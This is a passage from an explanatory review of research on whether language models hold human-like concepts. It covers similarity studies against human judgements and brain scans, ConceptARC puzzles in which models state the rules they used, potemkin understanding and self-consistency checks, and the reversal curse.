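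The model supplied the right word 79.5% of the time after one example, rising to 89.5% after 24. The descriptions came from a public database, so the model might have memorised them, but it was still right 83.0% of the time with newly written descriptions. In another check, Xu and colleagues included the description they were about to ask about as an example, paired with a false label such as a random letter. The model copied the label when this was the only example, but increasingly gave the right word as they added correct examples for other objects, so it was not simply looking up the description in the prompt.

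Their results also suggest that the task can be easier than it looks. When they completely scrambled the word order in each description, the model still got 77.5% right, so it could usually find the object from a few relevant words without working out how the description connected them.

Xu and colleagues then calculated how similar the model's representations of different objects were and compared the results with human judgements. They did the same with two older kinds of representation, word vectors and sense vectors. Word vectors are based on which words appear near each other in large collections of text. Sense vectors add information from WordNet, a dictionary database that records how word meanings are related.

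| Source of the similarities | Odd-one-out choices predicted | Objects put in the right category | Correlation with ratings of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (FastText) | 43.5% | 77.9% | 0.46 |
| Sense vectors (DeConf) | 49.7% | 85.1% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 90.6% | 0.78 |

The ceiling for the odd-one-out choices was 67.7%. In a further test, the researchers used the model's activity to rank the members of a category on a feature, such as animals by speed or size. The rankings correlated with people's ratings at a median of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. A single fixed measure of similarity would not be enough for this test, because the order changes with the feature. A cheetah, for example, ranks near the top for speed but only in the middle for size.

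### What patterns in text can explain

"Hammer" and "saw" appear in similar sentences, so a program that only tracks which words appear together will treat them as similar. This could explain much of the odd-one-out results. Word vectors cover about 30% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling, sense vectors 48% and Llama 56%. Sorting objects into broad categories is even easier. In Zheng and colleagues' study, sense vectors matched the lists fitted to people's choices on this task, at 84.6%, although sense vectors predicted only 49% of those choices. Neat groups of animals, food and tools are therefore weak evidence that a model has human-like concepts.

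The similarity ratings are harder to explain by simple association. Coffee and cups are associated but not similar, and the ratings in the table's last column distinguish the two relations. Word vectors did much worse than Llama on these ratings, though they did about as well (both about 0.75) on another set that mainly measures how related two things are. This suggests that Llama's representations contain information about similarity that word vectors lack.

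Llama learned everything it has from text, so a more elaborate pattern in text could still explain the results. That doesn't count against its having concepts, since a person can have a concept of Mars learned only from books. Xu and colleagues found that better language models organise objects in more similar ways, and that models closer to Llama 3 70B in this respect scored higher on tests of language and reasoning. But these models learned from much the same kind of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models that learned from independent sources. Larger models with more training also tended to be closer to Llama, so the way they organise objects may not be what raised their scores.

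Ramidi and Scharp consider a similar problem across many such studies. They think a shared structure remains after accounting for standard data processing, but they reject the conclusion that AI systems are discovering a fundamental level of reality. People produced all the data, so the structure could come from the algorithms, human brains or the environments people live in.

Text alone also leaves gaps. Llama's predictions were worst for choices that depended on colour, followed by texture and shape. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who have to infer colours from other knowledge. Another group, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and reached the conclusion in their title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. In the odd-one-out task, though, part of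 the gap comes from the test, because people saw photographs while Llama received definitions. As *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes, one photograph may show a red apple and another a green one. A model could know that apples come in both colours but be unable to tell which one people saw.

### What the brain recordings add

Xu and colleagues also used brain scans of three people looking at 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. For each small block of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum that predicted its activity from Llama's representation of the object, then tested it on objects left out of the fit. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, particularly in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Word vectors explained little that Llama's representations did not. The 66 human dimensions explained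 much of the same activity as Llama's representations, and did better in the areas that process an image first.

Nobody was choosing an odd one out in the scanner, so this agreement can't be a product of how people approach that task. But it is less independent of the choices than it seems, because researchers already use the 66 human dimensions to predict brain activity, and a model whose lists closely resemble those dimensions will tend to predict it too. Du and colleagues' second result may therefore follow in part from their first. A coarse representation could also do fairly well, because whether a picture shows an animal or a building is already a good guide to activity in a region that responds more to places. Predicting how brain activity differs from one animal to another would be a stricter test.

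### From similarity to inference

If a system uses a single concept of a hammer to answer questions, different tests should show roughly the same similarities between hammers and other objects. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They estimated similarities from lists of features, choices among three words, and ratings of pairs on a scale of 1 to 7. The human results from any two methods shared 72% to 96% of their variation, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements from Americans. GPT-3's feature lists and choices shared 72% of their variation, but its ratings shared less than half with either.

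Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. It may also have been bad at using a rating scale, which is a separate skill, and it is now a very old model. Xu and colleagues studied Llama, a newer model, and describe its organisation of objects as independent of context because it barely changed once the prompt held 24 examples or more. But they varied only the examples and not the task, as Suresh and colleagues had, so it remains unclear whether newer models' concepts are stable across tasks.

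Even a stable set of similarities would not show that a model reasons with them. Xu and colleagues appeal to the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, and they argue that the relations they found approximate human meaning. But similarity is only one such relation, and knowing that a tomato resembles a lipstick in colour doesn't tell anyone which of the two will rot. They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation", and suggest that this may be why models sometimes reason badly.

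*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tests more directly whether models use their concepts. If someone learns that all birds have a certain property, they can infer that robins have it. A model might make this inference because robins are birds or because the two words have similar meanings, and a model that relied on similarity might wrongly extend the property to bats. In four language models, similarity correlated strongly with the answers and explained many of the mistakes. The researchers also intervened on the models' internal activity and found that the part responsible for these inferences reflected both category membership and similarity. This is better evidence of use than any match with human choices, although it concerns different models and doesn't show that they use the dimensions Du and colleagues found. The mistakes also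 don't show that the models lack the categories, because similarity influences people's inferences too.

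## Case: the rule behind a grid puzzle

A puzzle whose solution depends on a concept can provide better evidence than similarity judgements, which don't show whether a system can reason with the concept. The computer scientist François Chollet published a large set of such puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, giving the colour of every square in the result. Chollet intended the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

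AI systems usually receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. Here is the first grid of a pair, a small version of a puzzle described by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 4 for yellow:

```
2 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4 4 4 0
0 0 4 2 0 4 0
0 0 4 4 4 4 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first grid of a pair, a hollow yellow rectangle has one red square inside it and another outside. In the second grid, the inner square is green and nothing else has changed. After two more pairs like this, most people would conclude that red squares inside the rectangle turn green. But the first pair fits another rule equally well, that a red square turns green if it touches a yellow one. A test grid with a bigger rectangle and a red square in the middle that touches nothing would tell the two rules apart.

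### One concept in many puzzles

Solving one puzzle about containment is therefore weak evidence that a system has the concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) covers 16 concepts, including inside/outside, above/below and same/different, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. In the puzzles about sameness, one task is to keep only the objects that share a shape, another is to keep lines that point the same way, and a third is to check whether two halves of a grid match. A shortcut might work for one of these puzzles but is unlikely to work for all ten.

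People averaged 91% when they had three tries at each test grid, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. Many of the people's mistakes were near misses; one person copied an object into the correct place but deleted the original. Whether a grid is right therefore doesn't prove whether someone understood the rule, because they can understand it and still make a mistake, or get the right grid by using a different rule.

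### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell's group later asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which work through a problem at length before answering. The models received the grids either as digits or as pictures and had one try at each. The researchers compared them with people using unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures and described their rule after solving a puzzle.

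The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. A correct but unintended rule fits all the example pairs without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. These are the results when the models could also write and run Python code:

| Solver and input | Right grids | Intended rule | Correct but unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
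|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini, digits | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude, digits | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini, pictures | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude, pictures | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

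The last four columns are shares of the correct grids only. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell summarises the result as models giving the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

The figure for people is uncertain because it leaves out the 18.8% of correct grids for which the person's rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would be 93%, but if none of them did, it would be 74%, about the same as o3's. It is more certain that people gave a clearly unintended or incorrect rule for 7% of their correct grids, compared with 27% for o3.

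One puzzle reduces a row of colours to a single square, which has the colour at the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there was just one. That rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it has nothing to do with the middle. In another puzzle, coloured shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This tends to work because a partly covered shape has squares missing, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also have succeeded on the puzzle's other test grids. Accuracy on those grids therefore could not have exposed the flaw in the rule, but a new grid with a thin, sparse shape on top would.

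### What an unintended rule reveals

Sorting the rules requires judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 85% on average. Some of the classifications are also questionable. For an inside/outside puzzle, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta square black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues present this as a substitute for containment, but it comes close to a definition of "outside", because an area is outside a closed shape if a path can run from it to the edge of the grid without crossing the shape.

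Stating an unintended rule is also weak evidence that a model lacks the intended concept, because when several rules fit the examples, the model must partly guess which one the designer had in mind. Beger and colleagues ran three models three times on 48 of the test grids, and each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. Across four settings with digits, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids. It could evidently find most of the intended rules but did not reliably choose them.

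Judging the models by the rules they state also changes their ranking. o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule for about 57% of the 480 test grids, including grids they got wrong, although o3 got 21 percentage points more of the grids right. Some of o3's lead came from unintended rules that happened to work. A small part came from the strict marking, because Claude sometimes wrote a correct grid in the wrong format. Accepting those grids raises Claude's score from 55% to 59%, and from 60% to 72.5% in the setting without Python.

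With pictures and no Python, the three models each got 4% to 6% of the grids right. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had already reported that GPT-4's image version did much worse than its text version. But accuracy understates what the newer models had worked out. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles and got 29% of the grids right. Gemini's figures were 24% and 6%, and Claude's 14% and 7%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Reading the dimensions of a picture has little to do with understanding "inside", so this explanation for the wrong grids meets Millière and Rathkopf's requirement of independence.

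The pictures also help answer the objection that people might have invented rules about digits too if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. However, o3's share of intended rules was no higher with pictures (70%) than with digits (73%), so the digits are probably not the whole explanation. They may still be part of it, since o3 could use Python to turn a picture into numbers.

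### Whether a stated rule is the rule applied

A model might find the answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule the model stated. With digits, the two matched in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude.

This check is most informative when the grid is wrong. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit and the intended rule about the middle colour lead to the same right answer, so researchers can't tell from the grid which one Claude used. A wrong grid that matches an odd rule is much harder to explain unless the model used that rule or an equivalent one. About a quarter of o3's grids were wrong, and even if every mismatch between grid and stated rule was among them, roughly nine in ten of the wrong grids matched the rule o3 gave.

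The models had worked on the puzzle before writing their answer, so the match could also have arisen because they found the grid first and then composed a rule to fit it. Researchers could test this better by choosing a new grid for which the stated and intended rules give different results, then seeing which result the model produces. They could also ask for the rule in one session and the new grid in another, so that the model couldn't follow a sentence it had just written.

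*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) treats each puzzle as a small skill with several uses, only one of which is producing the output grid, and tests the rule in five ways. One analysis takes cases where the model has written a correct definition of the rule as a working program, and checks whether the model's other answers agree with it.

Another person can test whether a rule is complete by trying to follow it. Moskvichev and colleagues describe a study by Acquaviva and colleagues, in which people wrote instructions for solving ARC puzzles and others had to follow them without seeing the example pairs. The instructions were good enough about 88% of the time. This test would show when a model's stated rule is vague or incomplete, but not when the model states a well-written rule that it hadn't used.

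Extra test grids provide evidence that doesn't rely on words. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If its mistakes had been random slips, spread evenly over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.63 to the power of ten). So for some puzzles it had probably found a rule that works on every grid, while for others it had a partial rule or none. But solving all ten is a strict standard, since a solver that knew every rule and slipped on 5% of grids would meet it in only about 60% of puzzles.

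Too few examples may be part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' example pairs. With three pairs per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles, and with 24, it did so in 58%. More examples eliminate more of the rules that work only by coincidence.

Mondorf and colleagues then looked at internal activity to see which puzzles Qwen3.5-27B represented in similar ways. They took a puzzle, a second with the same label and a third with a different label, and recorded how often the first was closer to the second than to the third. Chance is 50%. In the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, the figure was 73.4% when the labels were operations such as recolouring or moving, and 64.5% when they were concepts such as inside/outside. The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by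 how the rule selects them. The researchers did not alter this activity, so they can't say whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

### Invented alphabets

Unintended rules also matter in the dispute over letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, with Lewis and Mitchell on one side and Webb's group on the other. In Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), some alphabets had up to 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. Someone who understands "the next letter" should be able to solve these puzzles too. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), the study compared three GPT models with 136 people, and the people did significantly better than every model.

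Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly which letter came before or after a given one in each alphabet. The models were usually right, so they had mostly understood the new order, but they often failed to use it to complete an analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested their explanation that the difficulty lay in counting positions. One alphabet in their study begins x y l k w b f z t and later includes j r q a h v g m. The task is to change k w b f in the same way that q a h v changes to q a h m. Since m comes two places after v, the answer replaces f with the letter two places after it, giving k w b t. Webb and colleagues let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people. It did equally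 well with a new alphabet, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

But some of the improvement could have come from step-by-step reasoning, which the version of GPT-4 with code usually wrote out. The researchers had told the version without code to give only its answer. Better evidence for the counting explanation comes from one type of problem, where the version with code got nine out of ten wrong. It used code to measure the gap between letters only in the one it got right.

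Webb and colleagues also examined the mistakes and found that 46% followed a valid alternative rule. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the invented alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and that gives h a q r j. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors were of this kind, so people choose unintended rules as well, at least when the intended one depends on an unfamiliar alphabet.

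These models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same trouble with counting. Beger and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5.2 by replacing the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. The symbols show which squares match just as the digits do, so a rule about shapes or positions should still work. Over two runs on the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On a harder successor to ARC, its accuracy fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other.

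Beger and colleagues think the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits and may have used shortcuts based on them. The test can't separate these two explanations, because rows of symbols are also less familiar to a model than rows of digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format but break any rule that depends on one colour having a higher number than another.

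### When accuracy reaches the ceiling

The latest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces pairs of grids with unfamiliar games. The system gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goals (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's latest flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

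OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes 99.9% as the test's ceiling. Scores with the standard software still distinguish between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it. But when two systems both score close to 100%, accuracy can't show whether they rely on the same rules. The rules they state can differ, and those differences predict which system will fail when a puzzle changes.

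A coincidental rule is also less likely to get a player through a game than through a grid puzzle. A player with the wrong rule will soon find that an action doesn't have the effect it expected, so efficient play over many levels is good evidence that the player's rules are accurate for that game, though they may not involve the concepts a person would use. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down how the games worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Researchers could classify those rules as Beger and colleagues did, then alter a game so that a rule about objects and a rule about individual squares lead to different moves. The 2025 percentages come from much weaker models, so they can't be used to predict the results of such a test.

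## Case: knowledge that can be stated but not used, and the reverse

When a model stated a rule for a grid puzzle, the grid it produced usually followed that rule. With concepts that have a textbook definition, a model's use of the concept matches its stated definition less often. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a model's mistakes about a concept "potemkins" when the model has passed a test that would show understanding in a person. The word comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

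### Why exams work on people

A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition, write incorrect haikus and accept other people's incorrect ones. People misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways, so an examiner can choose a handful of questions such that anyone with a common misunderstanding will get at least one wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone.

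They put this formally. Let X contain every possible definition and example of a concept. An interpretation f labels each member of X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone S then satisfies:

if f is in F_h and agrees with f* on everything in S, then f = f*

Models have their own set of possible interpretations of a concept, F_l. If one of these matches the correct interpretation, f*, on the exam questions, S, but differs from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

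According to the paper's abstract, human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The proof shows only that sharing our misunderstandings would be enough to make the exams valid. It isn't necessary, because an exam might also catch a misunderstanding that no person has. The formalism also treats every slip as a misunderstanding. A poet who once miscounts a syllable has an interpretation other than f*, even though she knows what a haiku is. The argument therefore shows that exams could fail with models, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

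### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept. They then had to judge whether given examples fit the concept, write new examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fit or no longer fit.

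The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, so a correct definition could hardly distinguish one model from another. The researchers then counted errors on the other tasks whenever a model had defined the concept correctly. Because guessing gets half of the classification questions right, they doubled the error rate on that task, which makes the published average 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post then halves the writing and editing rates too, though the researchers had not doubled those. These are the plain error rates, with each domain's figure averaged over the seven models:

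| Domain | Classifying examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All (as published) | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and the hardest for writing, while the biases were the hardest for classifying and the easiest for writing. The details of the tasks may explain this. One writing task in game theory asks for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse) and sometimes no repeated numbers. Someone who understands Pareto optimality might still need several attempts. For the biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority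 view of three psychologists. A model can understand a bias such as catastrophizing and still disagree with the majority about whether a particular post shows it.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write in the scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise this. So it had information about how the words sound when it judged the verse, and did not use it while writing. However, a language model cannot go back and change a word, so the earlier words in a line may have left it no good rhyme.

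Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter initial test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. If each model either had or lacked each concept, a few correct classifications should have identified the concepts it had. The result looks more like scattered errors. A model that gets each example right 80% of the time will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), regardless of how it did on earlier examples.

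The study has no human scores. The researchers argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. In the LessWrong post, the writer replies that students memorise definitions they can't apply, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The study shows that a good definition is a poor guide to what these models can do, but without a human comparison it can't show how much better a guide a definition is for people.

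### Models that reject their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the student who thought a haiku was 5-8-5, or it might apply different ideas on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. The paper reports doubled rates. Halving them shows that the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini, a reasoning model, at less than 2%.

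The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. But GPT-4o's verse may come from a single representation that it applied poorly, just as a person with only one idea of a horse can draw a bad horse and then say that it doesn't look like one. Consistency doesn't guarantee understanding, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

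A second procedure uses no human graders. A model answers a benchmark question, writes related questions, answers those and grades its own answers. Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone says "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and answered that the two people are third cousins. This applied the concept correctly, because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the two people share great-great-grandparents. But when Claude graded the answer, it marked it wrong. Across the models, 31% of gradings differed from the expected verdict.

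Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) came closest to repeating the 2025 study on newer models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, they ran 12 kinds of self-check on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they checked their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they checked their own non-examples. The 2025 result is 0.78 on the same scale, but the studies used different concepts, so we can't tell from these scores whether models have improved. GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the first study and close to perfect on several of the checks in the second, so the choice of concepts evidently matters a great deal.

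Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with mistakes that doctors had identified in models' medical answers. Across only ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, consistency about a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The pattern across models also depended heavily on one check, which tests whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. For example, a model that leaves out a safety warning and later approves the answer counts as consistent because it makes the same mistake twice.

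### Whether applying a concept is just harder

Applying a definition can take several more steps than reciting it, so some gap between the two would appear even if both drew on the same knowledge. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests this by keeping the required knowledge fixed while making it harder to apply. None of the eight models tested did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. When the researchers put the relevant knowledge in the prompt, all but one of the models scored at least 83% at the middle level, but scores at the hardest level still ranged from 63% to 94%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised the hardest-level scores by a further 3 to 15 points. A model can therefore fail a demanding question even when the prompt contains the knowledge it needs, so one such failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

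Researchers can also exaggerate the gap by how they choose cases. *CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could usually recite the definition behind a mathematics exercise it had failed. For example, it correctly restated the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations. But the researchers looked only at exercises GPT-4o had failed, so they couldn't tell how often it both recites a theorem and applies it correctly.

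Difficulty is less likely to explain a result in *The Grounding Gap* (2026). When asked to rate words on a list of dimensions that psychologists use to describe abstract words, the best recent model answered much as people do, with a correlation of 0.76 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. But when models described abstract concepts freely, they did not draw on those dimensions as people do. Free description is not obviously harder than rating, but it has no right answer, so the difference may only mean that models describe concepts differently from people.

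The same gap can appear inside a single response. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified, often by leaving something out. In some cases, a model raised the problem that made the definition false in its written reasoning, then dismissed it and accepted the definition. In others, the model filled in the missing phrase itself. Charitable human readers do that too, so this mistake is weaker evidence of a faulty concept than the first.

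### Facts available from one end

A model can also fail to use a fact for reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned language models on facts about them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new text.) Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw each fact in 30 different wordings, all in the same order. These are the scores of the largest version of GPT-3:

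| Order in training | Given the name, asked for the description | Given the description, asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The model easily supplies names for one set of facts but fails to do so for the other, so neither kind of question is too hard in itself. Its success depends on whether the question presents the information in the same order as the training text.

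The model may have learned the reversed fact but not produced it. Berglund and colleagues checked this with the name-first facts by comparing the probability the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random one. This measure is more sensitive and can reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't show, but they found no detectable difference.

They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the name of a parent it had identified, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in the table.

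Their tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, making B likely after it, but doesn't train the model to get from B to A. If so, a different kind of training should help, and two papers found that it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that the language model Llama scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which is trained with a different objective, scored about 80%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also reported large gains from training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. The curse therefore results from how some models learn, but tests on these early models can't show how much of it remains in current ones.

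### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues noticed that models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity facts or put all of them in its prompt. The model then had to match a description to one of four names. It was nearly always right when the facts were in the prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning.

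Random guessing would score about 25%, and the original model scored close to that. Fine-tuning made it worse because the training text included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after a description. The fine-tuned model always picked those names, whatever the description. It had learned which names tend to come last, and this could have hidden some weak knowledge of the right answer. A fairer test would offer only names that the model had never seen after a description.

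The contrast was smaller on other material. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, but replaced their names with invented words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". A model that had learned that gruds are a type of abmes then had to work out that abmes include gruds. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from other facts in the network. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better still, but questions about a category stayed hard under both methods when training had given only one fact about it.

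Gemini can reverse a relation when the statement is in its prompt, so it understands what "is" means. After fine-tuning, it had the facts in a form it could use for only one kind of question. Its knowledge of the facts was reflexive even though its ability to reason was flexible, much as a person might need to hum a song from the beginning to recall a line in the middle. The same comparison helps researchers interpret other failures to use knowledge. If a model succeeds once the premise is in the prompt, it had failed to retrieve the premise or to notice that it was relevant. If it still fails, as at the hardest level of KLEAR, the problem is in its reasoning.

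Lampinen and colleagues found a solution consistent with this explanation. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out what follows from them, including the reversals, and added these inferences to the training text. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked as well as prompting, and sometimes better. The model could now answer reversed questions because it had learned the reversed facts too. A later test using those same questions would suggest that the model's knowledge was flexible, when it might only have stored more answers.

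### Grammar in predictions and in answers

Grammar seems to provide the opposite case, in which a model's behaviour reflects a distinction that its answers do not. Researchers measure this behaviour by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that after "every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 6% and "have" 0.2%. If the rest of the sentence is the same in both cases and has the same probability, the grammatical sentence is 30 times as probable.

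*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities that models assign to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about language. The answers were generally less accurate than the probabilities, and the two agreed less the less a question resembled predicting the next word. Hu and Levy warn that a wrong answer therefore can't prove that a model lacks a grammatical distinction, and that researchers lose the better measure when companies don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities. However, a model could prefer "every child has" to "every child have" just because it is a more common string of words, so pairs of unusual sentences are a better test of grammar.

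This is close to Stich's example of people whose language system stores a rule that they can't state or reason from. But people can tell when a sentence sounds wrong, and linguists rely on such judgements because they assume that speakers have some access to their own grammar. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested that assumption on 21 open models. They asked whether a model's answers about grammar predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. Correct answers alone wouldn't show access, because a model could draw them from grammar advice on the internet.

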